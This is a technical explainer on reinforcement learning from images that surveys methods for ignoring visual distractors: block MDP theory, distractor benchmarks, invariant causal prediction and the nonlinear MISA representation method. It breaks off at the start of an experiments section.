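# Learning to ignore visual distractors in reinforcement learning from pixels: causal, bisimulation and domain-adversarial methods

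## Agents trained from images and the distractors they see

In reinforcement learning from pixels, an agent, such as a simulated robot, receives camera images as input and a numerical reward as its only measure of success. Much of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task. Distractors are visual variations that affect neither the reward nor the part of the state on which the reward depends, such as the clouds above a motorway, the colour of the wall behind a robot or small shifts of the camera. An agent can still come to depend on them, and its behaviour then breaks down when they change. *DMC-VB*, a 2024 benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data, describes such agents as "often remarkably brittle to minor visual variations" in things like background or camera viewpoint.

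Causal, bisimulation and domain-adversarial methods all modify the same basic learning set-up to make the part of the agent that processes images discard distractors.

### The walker and its learning problem

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of physics-simulated tasks that researchers in this area now usually test their methods on. One of the simulated bodies is the walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Its state consists of 18 numbers, the positions and velocities of its body and joints, which determine what can happen next. At every time step the agent chooses an action, six numbers between -1 and 1 that drive the joints, and the simulator returns a new state and a reward between 0 and 1. In the walking task, the reward depends on how upright the torso is, whether it is above a minimum height, and how fast the walker moves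 forward. Evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so total scores run from 0 to 1,000.

The mathematical name for this arrangement is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ after action $a$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

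$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a typical choice, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first.

An agent that learns from pixels receives an observation $x$ instead of the walker's 18 numbers. The observation is usually a short stack of consecutive frames, because a single frame shows where a leg is but not how fast it is swinging. An encoder $\phi$, which is a convolutional neural network, turns the stack into a vector $\phi(x)$ called the representation or latent state. The policy and the value function take only this vector as input. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*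 (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) uses a vector with 50 entries in its experiments.

Many of the methods build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains two networks on top of the encoder. The critic estimates $Q$ and the actor is the policy. SAC stores each transition $(x,a,r,x')$ in a replay buffer, draws random batches from it, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

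$$\left(Q(\phi(x),a)-r-\gamma\left[\bar Q(\phi(x'),a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid\phi(x'))\right]\right)^2.$$

Here $a'$ is an action sampled from the current policy and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target stable. The actor minimises $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid\phi(x))-Q(\phi(x),a)$. This favours actions with high estimated value, while the $\alpha$ term encourages some randomness. In common implementations the actor and critic share one encoder, and only the critic's error trains it.

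### How the background gets into the representation

Neither SAC loss has a term for the background. The encoder learns whatever reduces the critic's error, so how it treats background pixels depends on what the training images contained.

If the walker trains in front of a single blue wall, the colour is constant, and any weight the encoder puts on those pixels adds a fixed offset that later layers can absorb. If someone then paints the wall red, the offset changes and the actor receives vectors unlike any in its training. If the walker instead trains in front of two walls, one blue and one red, and happens to fall more often in front of the red one early on, colour predicts return in the replay buffer. The encoder can then reduce the critic's error by passing colour along, which makes the value estimate depend partly on wall colour.

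More variety in training would remove such coincidences, but standard methods need a lot of it. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that agents need many thousands of training environments before they succeed in new ones. In this literature, an environment is one version of the task, with its own visual appearance but the same underlying dynamics and reward as the other versions.

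In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) measured how much a change of scene hurts agents trained without distractors. They trained several algorithms on six clean DeepMind Control tasks and altered the images only at test time. The best methods lost half their score when a new background was blended in at a weight below 0.1, so the original background still made up more than nine-tenths of the blend. Camera changes also halved the score at 0.2 of their full range, while changes in the colour of the robot and other objects did so only at 0.6. Clean training images probably contribute to this sensitivity. As Stone and colleagues point out, every change in a clean DeepMind Control image reflects a change in the task's state, so an encoder that responds to everything is not penalised during training.

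Reconstruction is a popular way to give the encoder a richer signal than reward. A second network, the decoder $g$, redraws the image from $\phi(x)$, and both networks are trained to minimise $\lVert g(\phi(x))-x\rVert^2$. This provides thousands of targets per image, compared with one from reward. It works well on plain backgrounds. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues found that SLAC, an agent that learns a dynamics model with a reconstruction loss, generally did best of the methods they compared when nothing moved behind the robot.

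The reconstruction loss weights all pixels equally. If the walker's body covers a tenth of the image, nine-tenths of the terms in the loss concern something else. If two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, show the same pose in front of different videos, an encoder that ignores the background gives them the same vector, so the decoder must output the same image for both. The best it can output is their average, with a total squared error of $\tfrac12\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2$, which grows with the difference between the two backgrounds. Minimizing the loss therefore requires storing the background, and longer training will not change this.

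Models that predict over time can store distractors for another reason. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes it in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a model of the world and use it to train their policies. Dreamer's model assumes that once the latent state is known, earlier images add no information about the current one. When a video plays behind the walker, this assumption can hold only if the latent state also records what the video is showing.

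Removing the decoder does not by itself stop an encoder from representing distractors. Contrastive predictive methods train an encoder to distinguish the true future observation from decoys, without reconstructing any pixels. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues argue that these methods are also meant to capture every predictable feature, and much of a smoothly moving background is predictable.

### What the theory assumes about the images

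Whether an encoder can drop the background without losing anything useful depends on how the images come about. The standard model is the block MDP, which Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, named and defined. A hidden state $s$ moves according to $p(s'\mid s,a)$. At each step it emits an observation $x$ with probability $q(x\mid s)$, and the agent sees only $x$. The block assumption is that no observation can come from two different hidden states. The set of possible images then splits into separate blocks, one for each state, and there is a perfect decoding function $f^*$ that returns the state behind any image. It follows that the images have Markov dynamics of their own:

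$$P(x'\mid x,a)=q\big(x'\mid f^*(x')\big)\,p\big(f^*(x')\mid f^*(x),a\big).$$

The current image identifies the hidden state, the hidden state changes, and the next image is sampled from the new state's block.

The assumption allows any number of images per state, even infinitely many, so a pose may appear in front of any scenery. But each image must correspond to only one state. If a pillar in the foreground hides the walker's legs, two poses can produce the same image, and no encoder can tell from that image which pose produced it. Even without such an obstruction, a single frame violates the assumption because it doesn't show speed, so Zhang, McAllister and colleagues treat a stack of frames as an approximation to the full state.

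The assumption makes the problem much smaller. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of results on how much experience an agent needs, explains that a good decoder reduces the task to an ordinary MDP with $m$ hidden states, so the guarantees depend on $m$ instead of on the number of possible images. Du and colleagues concede that the assumption "appears severe" but note that efficient learning requires it if the reward may depend on the hidden state in arbitrary ways. They also assume finitely many hidden states, but the walker's joint angles are continuous, so for the walker the guarantees are at best a guide.

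Zhang, Lyle and colleagues extend the block MDP to several environments. Each environment $e$ has its own emission function $q_e$, but the hidden states, actions and transition probabilities are the same in all of them. They also require that any image that can occur in two environments come from the same hidden state in both. Changes in wall colour easily satisfy this condition, but changes in camera angle can violate it. For example, a walker leaning forward by ten degrees in front of a level camera looks the same as an upright walker seen by a camera rolled by ten degrees, unless the floor or another reference is in view.

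In this version the noise in the image is fresh at every step. Television static would qualify, but a video does not, since each of its frames follows from the one before. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues therefore also define a relaxed block MDP, in which a distractor variable $\eta$ has dynamics of its own:

$$p(x'\mid x,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,p_e(\eta'\mid s,\eta),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the hidden states behind $x$ and $x'$. The subscript $e$ lets the distractors follow a different law in each environment, with traffic behind the walker in one and swaying trees in another. Since $s$ appears in the second factor, distractors may even react to the walker. A bystander who steps back as it approaches is allowed. But $\eta$ does not appear in the first factor, so the bystander may not push the walker, and the distractors may not change the expected reward either.

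A stricter model is the exogenous block MDP of Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, adopt it for a large comparison of methods. The hidden state is now a pair $(s,\xi)$ of task-relevant state and noise, and its transitions factorise:

$$p(s',\xi'\mid s,\xi,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(\xi'\mid\xi).$$

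Each part of this is a claim about the world that could be false:

- The factor $p(s'\mid s,a)$ permits the walker's own dynamics to be random but forbids the noise from influencing them. An object in the background that can roll into the walker's path is not noise.
- The factor $p(\xi'\mid\xi)$ permits scenery of any complexity, including videos and the change from day to night. It forbids scenery that responds to the agent. The bystander who steps back is out, and so is a ball that the walker kicks away. The model can include such things only as part of $s$, even if they never affect the reward.
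- The product forbids a common cause. If one unpredictable gust both bends the trees and unbalances the walker, the two next states are correlated even after conditioning on everything in the present.
- The reward is a function $R(s,a)$, which leaves no room for $\xi$. A task that pays the agent for stopping at a red light cannot treat the colour of the light as noise.

The block assumption still holds for the pair $(s,\xi)$, so one can decode an image into the pair and discard $\xi$. Together, these two steps form the ideal encoder. Ordinary video backgrounds fit this model. Luo and colleagues write the noise as a frame counter, $\xi_t=(\xi_{t-1}+1)\bmod N$ for a video of $N$ frames. For a still image, $\xi$ never changes.

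The factorisation describes the world, but the agent's behaviour can make the task state and the noise dependent. Efroni and colleagues call a policy endogenous if its actions in a given task state do not depend on the noise. They give an example of a policy without this property, with one bit of task state and one bit of noise, in which the distribution over next states no longer factorises. Similarly, if the walker takes longer strides in front of red walls, stride and wall colour become correlated in its replay buffer, although neither affects the other in the simulator. An encoder trained on that buffer can pick up the correlation, so a small early dependence on colour might reinforce itself.

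### The test beds

Nearly all the experiments take a simulated task and change how it looks. In the simplest version, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues give two training environments random background colours and test on two more. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues use nine DeepMind Control tasks at three levels of difficulty: the plain background, coloured circles that drift behind the robot like ideal gas molecules, and clips from Kinetics, a large natural video dataset.

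The Kinetics backgrounds go back to *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018). That paper used driving videos to replace the black areas of Atari games and the floor under simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, an older task collection. In the four Atari games it illustrated in detail, agents did best on the original black background, worse when random noise replaced it, and worst with video.

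On the robot tasks, scores were similar with and without the video, so Zhang, Wu and Pineau replaced the whole image with random noise. Two standard algorithms still learned policies as good as before, because those policies ignored their input and followed a fixed pattern of movement. Such an agent is robust to distractors, but its scores provide no evidence about the encoder, which is a good reason to include a blind control when claiming robustness.

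Stone and colleagues include such a control in the Distracting Control Suite. It varies three things in DeepMind Control tasks: the colours of all bodies in the scene, the position and roll of the camera, and the background, which it takes from up to 60 clips in the DAVIS 2017 video dataset. The colour and camera changes alter the robot's own pixels, so an agent that merely cut the robot out of its background would still have to deal with them. In the static setting the distractors change only between episodes, and in the dynamic setting they also change smoothly from frame to frame.

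The "easy" level uses four videos, shifts each colour channel by at most 0.1 and moves each camera angle by at most 9 degrees. "Medium" doubles all three values. The agents train with the distractors present. The table gives scores after 500,000 steps for SAC and for QT-Opt, which has no separate actor and searches for the action with the highest estimated value. Both randomly crop the training images and do poorly without this, even on clean backgrounds.

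| Agent and task | Clean | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, mean of six tasks | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC, walker | 762 | 60 | 249 | 25 | 31 |
| QT-Opt, mean of six tasks | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt, walker | 648 | 128 | 109 | 63 | 64 |

SAC's walker scores are noisy (the score of 249 has a standard error of 138), but the overall drop is far too large to be noise. In the medium dynamic setting, the agents score barely higher than the blind control, whose camera faces away from the robot.

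The distractors also do more harm together than their separate effects would predict. QT-Opt kept 80% of its clean score with easy dynamic camera changes alone, 97% with colour changes and 87% with video backgrounds. If the effects were independent, it would have kept about 68% with all three, but it kept 42%. A method that passes a test where only the background varies may do much worse when the camera moves as well. The benchmark is still in use, and Freed and colleagues report their main results on it.

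### Backgrounds seen in training and backgrounds that are new

Researchers use "robustness" for two different tests, one with the distractors the agent saw in training and one with new distractors. Luo and colleagues define the difference with the exogenous block MDP. In the test on unseen backgrounds, the task dynamics $p(s'\mid s,a)$, the starting states and the reward stay the same, while the noise has a different starting distribution or different dynamics.

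The test on seen backgrounds measures whether the agent can learn the task at all amid the clutter. The agent can pass it without ignoring anything. If the same still image is behind the walker throughout training and testing, the encoder can treat it like the earlier blue wall, and with a handful of clips it may be able to learn each one. Zhang, Wu and Pineau drew their training and test backgrounds from the same 840 videos, so their video results count as tests on seen backgrounds.

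Tests on unseen backgrounds come closer to what people usually mean by ignoring a distractor, but a low score is harder to interpret, because an agent that never learned to walk and one that learned but failed to transfer can get the same score. Scores on the training backgrounds help to tell these cases apart. When Stone and colleagues trained with more background videos, the task became harder to learn and scores on those videos fell, while scores on 30 held-out videos rose and then levelled off. The circles-to-Kinetics experiment of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues is a more demanding unseen test, because the kind of distractor changes as well as its content.

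It is hard to predict how difficult a given background will be. Luo and colleagues ran 14 pixel-based tasks with six kinds of background: plain, still images in grey or colour, videos in grey or colour, and random noise in every background pixel. Grey natural video, the setting that most bisimulation papers use, was not much harder than a plain background when agents trained and tested on the same clips, even for ordinary SAC. Random noise was the hardest. Zhang, Wu and Pineau found the reverse order in their Atari experiments, but the tasks and algorithms differ too much to say why. Every method trained with still images struggled on unseen backgrounds, and colour video produced a larger gap between seen and unseen scores than grey video did. A good score on grey video is therefore weaker evidence that an encoder discards distractors than the busy backgrounds might suggest.

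Any method that does better than plain SAC needs some training signal that indicates what is irrelevant. Causal methods, which derive from a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction, keep only the features that predict the reward and the next state in the same way in every training environment. Bisimulation methods discard differences between images that affect neither the present reward nor future rewards. Domain-adversarial methods discard information that would let a classifier identify which environment an image came from, typically by reversing the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Causal and domain-adversarial methods require each training image to be labelled with its environment, whereas bisimulation methods need only the rewards and transitions that SAC already stores.

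## Finding causal variables by comparing environments

When a walker trains in front of both blue and red walls, its data can reveal which relationships between variables stay the same across environments, which data from a single environment cannot. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) used this comparison in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* to develop a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). They designed it for tables of data, such as measurements of gene activity. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues adapted it to find the variables an agent needs to predict its future rewards.

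### Interventions and stable predictors

An intervention is an outside change to how one variable gets its value. A do-intervention fixes the variable at a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. A soft intervention keeps the usual causes but changes the random noise added to their effect. Peters and colleagues describe both with structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its direct causes, or parents, plus independent noise. An intervention changes one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged.

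For example, suppose that a walker's speed $Y$ depends on the push $U$ of its legs, and that a speedometer on its torso shows a reading $M$:

$$Y=U+\varepsilon,\qquad M=Y+\eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise. Both the push and the reading help to predict the speed. If someone fits a worse speedometer, $\eta$ grows and $M$ becomes a poor guide to $Y$. If someone glues the needle in place, $M$ carries no information at all. In both cases $Y=U+\varepsilon$ still holds, so a prediction based on the push is as accurate as before. Even an intervention on the push changes only which values of $U$ occur, and not how the speed follows from them.

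In general, the distribution of a target given all of its parents stays the same under any intervention that does not change the target's equation. Tilting the floor would change the equation for speed, so ICP's assumptions exclude it. If we condition on only some of the parents, or on indirect causes instead, the distribution can change. The current in the walker's motors, for example, determines the push, but changing the gears would alter the relation between current and speed.

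### How invariant causal prediction works

ICP reasons backwards from this property. It needs a target, a list of candidate predictors, and data labelled by environment, but not a record of which variables the interventions affected. Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. The faster one compares residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values:

1. List every subset $S$ of the candidates, including the empty set.
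2. For each subset, fit one linear regression of the target on $S$, using the data of all environments together, and compute the residuals.
3. Compare the residuals in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for equal means and an F-test for equal variances. Reject the subset if the p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is below a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 0.05.
4. Return $\hat S$, the variables that belong to every subset that survived.

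The table applies these steps to the speedometer example with equal amounts of data from three environments. In the baseline environment, the push and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The second environment raises the push variance to 4, and the third raises the speedometer noise variance to 6. The entries are the residual variances that ICP would find with unlimited data.

| Predictors of speed | Baseline | More varied push | Noisier speedometer | Outcome |
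|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 2 | Rejected |
| Push | 1 | 1 | 1 | Accepted |
| Reading | 0.72 | 1.39 | 2.12 | Rejected |
| Push and reading | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 | Rejected |

Using both the push and the speedometer gives smaller errors than using the push alone in all three environments, so an ordinary regression would use both. But its accuracy depends on how noisy the speedometer is. In a fourth environment with a speedometer noise variance of 100, the same regression would have a residual variance of about 8, while the regression on the push alone would still have 1.

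With real data, several subsets often survive, which is why the last step takes their intersection. If $S^*$ is the true set of parents, Peters and colleagues prove that

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

A valid test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If the test does not reject $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets ICP intersects, so the intersection contains only variables in $S^*$. This happens with probability at least $1-\alpha$ however many other subsets ICP tests, because the argument relies only on the test of $S^*$.

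This guarantee protects against false inclusions but not omissions, so an empty answer always satisfies it. With data from a single environment, the empty set is a valid explanation and ICP returns no variables. Removing the middle environment from the table has the same effect, because the speed then has the same distribution in every remaining environment and the empty set passes.

The guarantee held in simulations. Across 100 settings with 1,000 datasets each, ICP wrongly selected a variable in at most about 5% of cases, while every other method had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using normal yeast and strains with one deleted gene as the two environments. ICP produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against held-back deletions, and six were correct. The best alternative got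 two out of eight.

### Why the reward's direct causes are not enough

If the target is the reward, ICP looks for the reward's parents. An agent needs more than these, as Zhang, Lyle and colleagues illustrate with CartPole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward. But when the pole leans by five degrees, the expected return is higher if it is swinging back up than if it is falling. An encoder that kept only position and angle would give the agent the same input in both cases. To predict the return, it must also keep the two velocities, which determine the next position and angle. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) contrasts this with regression, where the target's parents are the right set of variables.

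The variables to keep are therefore the causal ancestors of reward, meaning those that influence present or future reward, directly or through other variables. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that they are sufficient under three assumptions:

- **Block structure.** The environments form a block MDP, in which the observation is now a list of variables and the hidden state is some subset of them.
- **Temporal causation.** Variables at time $t$ can affect only the reward at time $t$ and the variables at time $t+1$. Given the present, any two variables at the next step are independent. This rules out effects within a single step and noise that two variables share.
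- **Single interventions.** Each environment results from a do-intervention or soft intervention on one observed variable.

Let $S$ contain the variables that enter the reward function and all of their ancestors, and let $\phi_S(x)=[x]_S$ be the function that keeps these variables and drops the rest. Their Theorem 1 establishes that $\phi_S$ is a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment. This means that if two observations agree on $S$, then for every action they have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next values of $S$. (The same condition defines a bisimulation, the basis of the second family of methods.)

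The reward part is immediate, since $S$ includes everything that enters the reward. For the transitions, the proof uses the fact that $S$ contains the parents of each of its members, so the next values of $S$ depend on the current values of $S$ and the action alone. By temporal causation, the transition probability splits into two factors,

$$P(x'\mid x,a)=f([x]_S,a,[x']_S)\;P([x']_{S^c}\mid x,a),$$

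where $S^c$ is the set of dropped variables. Summing over all possible values of the dropped variables turns the second factor into 1. What remains does not depend on the dropped variables at all, so the agent can ignore them at no cost.

### The linear algorithm

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues find the ancestors by applying ICP repeatedly. The first call has the reward as its target and returns the reward's parents. Each of these becomes the target of another call, with the variables at the previous time step as candidates. The algorithm continues until it has processed every variable it found. In CartPole it would go from the reward to position and angle, and from there to the velocities. (The published pseudocode skips any variable that is already in the selected set, which would stop the search after the parents. The check should be for variables that have already served as a target.)

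Each call could make a false inclusion, so with $n$ variables the algorithm runs each call at level $\alpha/n$, which keeps the total risk of including a non-ancestor at about $\alpha$. Omissions can still accumulate. If the call for the pole's angle misses the angular velocity, the algorithm may never look for the causes of angular velocity. Omissions are probably worse for an agent, since a missing velocity makes balancing difficult in every environment, while an extra input may do harm only when it changes.

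Zhang, Lyle and colleagues tested the algorithm on a system of three variables:

$$x_1^{t+1}=x_1^t+\epsilon_1,\qquad x_2^{t+1}=x_2^t+\epsilon_2,\qquad x_3^{t+1}=x_2^t+\epsilon_3.$$

The variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ drift at random, and $x_3$ is a noisy copy of the previous value of $x_2$. Nothing depends on $x_3$. The three training environments have soft interventions on the noise terms. The paper does not specify a reward. If the reward is a noisy sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, ICP rejects every subset that is missing $x_1$ or $x_2$, because the residuals then contain the missing variable, whose distribution differs between environments. It accepts $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and also $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$, where $x_3$ gets a weight of zero. The intersection of the accepted sets is $\{x_1,x_2\}$. Further calls to ICP add no variables, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each caused only by their own past.

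They then trained one linear predictor on the two selected variables and another on all three, and tested both in new environments that forced $x_3$ to fixed values. The first had zero generalisation error. The second put a small weight on $x_3$, so its error grew without limit as the forced values became more extreme. A weight of 0.01 shifts the prediction by only about 0.01 when $x_3$ is near 1, but by 10 when $x_3$ is 1,000.

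*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes irrelevant variables that are uncorrelated with the target's noise from those that are correlated with it. The first kind only makes estimates less precise, and its weight shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The second kind, such as the speedometer reading, biases a regression however much data there is. In the three-variable system, $x_3$ is of the first, milder kind, so ordinary regression would find nearly the right weights with enough data.

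If the agent observes every variable, the assumptions of Theorem 1 exclude the second kind, because the noise in the next step cannot influence the present. It is then also possible to find the parents without comparing environments. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for fully observed variables and under standard causal assumptions, a variable is a direct cause of the reward exactly when the two remain dependent given all the other variables and the action. Checking this takes one test per variable and no environment labels. ICP is more useful when some variables are hidden or the analyst does not know which came first.

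### Which interventions the training environments need

Whether ICP finds all the parents of a target depends on how the environments differ. Peters and colleagues prove that it finds them all in linear systems with Gaussian noise if every variable other than the target has its own intervention. A single intervention is sometimes enough, but a poorly chosen one can be useless. In one of their counterexamples, $Y=X_2+X_3+\varepsilon_Y$ and $X_3=-X_2+\varepsilon_3$, so the influence of $X_2$ cancels out. Setting $X_2$ to zero, its average value, leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged. So does setting $X_3$ to zero if the noise terms of $X_2$ and $X_3$ have the same distribution. The empty set then passes the invariance test, so ICP finds neither cause. Gu and colleagues remark that ICP easily returns the empty set with too few interventions.

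In reinforcement learning, this requirement conflicts with Theorem 1. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues note in their appendix that the interventions must lie outside the ancestors of the reward, because otherwise the environments have different dynamics and no longer form a block MDP. But if the environments differ only in wall colour and the agent behaves the same way in all of them, the reward has the same distribution everywhere. The empty set then passes the invariance test, so ICP selects no variables. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues' result on when ICP finds all the ancestors instead assumes the conditions of Peters and colleagues, which require interventions on the ancestors too. The three-variable experiment also disturbs $x_1$ and $x_2$.

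The repeated calls make this harder because every ancestor is the target at some point, and interventions on the target aren't allowed in ICP. Peters and colleagues handled this in the yeast data by leaving out deletions of the target gene. For an agent, it might be simpler to start episodes from different states in different environments, which varies the ancestors without changing the equations that govern them.

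Methods that accept any representation that is stable in training can also fail when the training environments lack variety. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues give the example of a variable that is constant in every training environment, such as the colour of a wall that is always blue. Adding it to the true ancestors still gives a valid abstraction for those environments, but the abstraction fails once the wall changes colour. ICP's intersection would drop the wall colour, since the ancestors also pass the invariance test without it.

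Taking the intersection also drops some true causes. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes the alternative of using the surviving subset that predicts best. This may retain more of the causes, but it no longer guarantees that false ones are excluded. In the speedometer example without the third environment, the push and the reading together would pass the test and predict better than the push alone, so this rule would include the speedometer.

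### The cost of the search

The number of subsets doubles with each additional variable. The walker's state, as DeepMind Control provides it to agents, has 24 entries and therefore about 17 million subsets. Adding 100 distractor variables raises this to about $2\times10^{37}$. Peters and colleagues suggest first discarding unpromising candidates with a fast regression method and limiting the size of the subsets. For the yeast data, they kept ten candidates per gene and tested subsets of up to three, or 176 subsets per gene. But if the first step discards a true cause, ICP cannot recover it. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds its abstraction variable by variable and exploits sparsity, the fact that each variable may depend on only a few others.

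Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with linear relations, two environments and perfect knowledge of the covariances, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Their method instead uses a regression that penalises variables whose inclusion makes predictions vary between environments. It finds the causal solution with moderate computation if the relations among the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. Greedy search, which adds one variable at a time, is less promising. *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) reports that a greedy version kept missing causes that exhaustive search found, and that more data did not help. When several causes combine in the target's equation, adding just one of them may not make the predictions more stable, so the greedy search selects noise variables instead.

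Unlike a statistician with a fixed dataset, an agent can intervene through its own actions. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) uses this ability to test each variable separately instead of searching over subsets. The method collects 80 short trajectories with a simple hand-designed policy and 80 with purely random actions, then tests whether the typical change in each variable over 1, 5 or 10 steps differs between the two groups. It gives the agent the variables that differ and masks out the rest. The procedure takes about 32,000 simulation steps.

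They tested it on DeepMind Control tasks with numerical inputs and up to 100 added distractors, some of which had statistics similar to those of real state variables. On a reaching task with 50 distractors, SAC scored 12 with all inputs, 929 with the selected inputs and 925 with exactly the true ones. On the walker task with 100 distractors, the corresponding scores were 414, 842 and 785. With 50 distractors, SAC did better on the walker without selection (902 against 792), so selection is most useful when distractors far outnumber the real variables.

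However, Liu and colleagues select what the agent can influence rather than what affects its reward. Their method would discard a traffic light that the agent must obey but cannot change, and keep a ball that the agent can kick but has no use for. ICP would ideally keep the traffic light and discard the ball.

### Linear relations and ready-made variables

Linearity is the easier of the two remaining restrictions to relax. Even CartPole is nonlinear, since gravity acts on the pole through the sine of its angle. Peters and colleagues extend ICP to nonlinear relations by accepting a subset of variables if the target is independent of the environment label given that subset. The guarantee still holds if a valid test of this independence is available, but such tests are harder to construct than a comparison of linear residuals.

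The need for ready-made variables is a more serious obstacle for an agent that sees only images. Pixels cannot serve as these variables, because the same pixel may show the walker's leg in one frame and the wall in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to the state. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) addresses the earlier step of learning state variables from images, specifically ones that the agent can control independently. In the second half of their paper, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues instead train an encoder to produce an invariant representation directly. This method does not select variables, and it loses the guarantee that selection provided.

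## Learning a causal representation from images

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues call their method for images nonlinear MISA, after the "model-irrelevance state abstraction" it is meant to learn. It keeps the idea that the same dynamics should hold in every environment, but replaces ICP's statistical tests with several neural networks trained together.

### The parts of nonlinear MISA

The method encodes each image as two codes. A shared encoder $\phi$ produces the code that should hold the task state, and a shared dynamics model $f_s$ predicts how an action changes it. Each training environment $e$ also has a private encoder $\psi_e$ and a private dynamics model $f_\eta^e$. These are trained only on that environment's images and should capture its distractors. A decoder $g$ generates the next image from the two predicted codes. A reward model $R$ predicts the reward from the shared code before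 and after the action. A classifier $C$ predicts which of the $N$ training environments an image came from, using only the shared code.

If a walker trains in front of a blue wall and a red one, $\phi$ should record the pose, the private encoders should record the wall, and the decoder should combine the two. The prediction errors for images and rewards are

$$J_D=\sum_e\mathbb{E}\left\lVert g\big(f_s(a,\phi(x)),\,f_\eta^e(a,\psi_e(x))\big)-x'\right\rVert^2,\qquad J_R=\sum_e\mathbb{E}\big(R(\phi(x),a,\phi(x'))-r\big)^2,$$

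and the full objective, which the shared encoder minimises, is

$$J_{\text{ALL}}=J_D+\alpha_R J_R-\alpha_C H\big(C(\phi(x))\big).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the classifier's output, and $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ are weights. With two environments, the entropy is highest, at about 0.69, when the classifier gives each a probability of one half. It falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%. Because the objective subtracts the entropy, the encoder's loss is lower when the classifier's probabilities are closer to equal.

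In each round of training, the agent takes a step in every environment and stores each environment's transitions separately. The private networks then update on $J_D$ for their own environment, and the shared networks update on $J_{\text{ALL}}$ summed over all environments. The classifier updates last to improve its predictions, which opposes the encoder's objective.

The method is less causal than its origin suggests, because its only link to causal invariance is that all environments share $f_s$ and $R$. An adversarial classifier, closely related to gradient reversal, trains the shared code to exclude the wall colour, while image reconstruction trains it to retain information about the image. Reconstruction does less harm here than in an ordinary autoencoder because the private codes can store the background, although the networks still have to model every pixel.

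### What each part of the objective does

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues do not remove the terms one at a time in their experiments, but the equations show what could go wrong without each of them:

- **The classifier.** The decoder can read the wall colour from either code, so $J_D$ is equally low if $\phi$ copies it. Only the entropy term makes this costly.
- **The private networks.** Without them, the wall colour can reach the decoder only through $\phi$. The image loss then favours keeping it and the entropy term favours dropping it, so the result depends on the weights.
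- **The image loss.** Without $J_D$, the shared code needs only what predicts the immediate reward. In CartPole it could drop both velocities.
- **The reward loss.** Without $J_R$, the shared code can be empty. Each private encoder sees the whole image, so it can carry the pose as well as the wall, and a constant $\phi$ leaves the classifier with nothing to go on.

The last case also shows a weakness in the full objective, which does not force the shared code to contain all the causal ancestors of reward. Even with the reward loss, the private networks could encode the velocities while $\phi$ kept only the direct causes of the reward, and every prediction would be just as good. In practice, the shared networks probably tend to learn the common motion because they train on all the data, while each private network trains on only part of it. If an agent trains on the code at the same time, its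 critic's loss also pushes the encoder to keep the velocities, but neither effect guarantees that the shared code will contain them.

### Three experiments, one of which measures return
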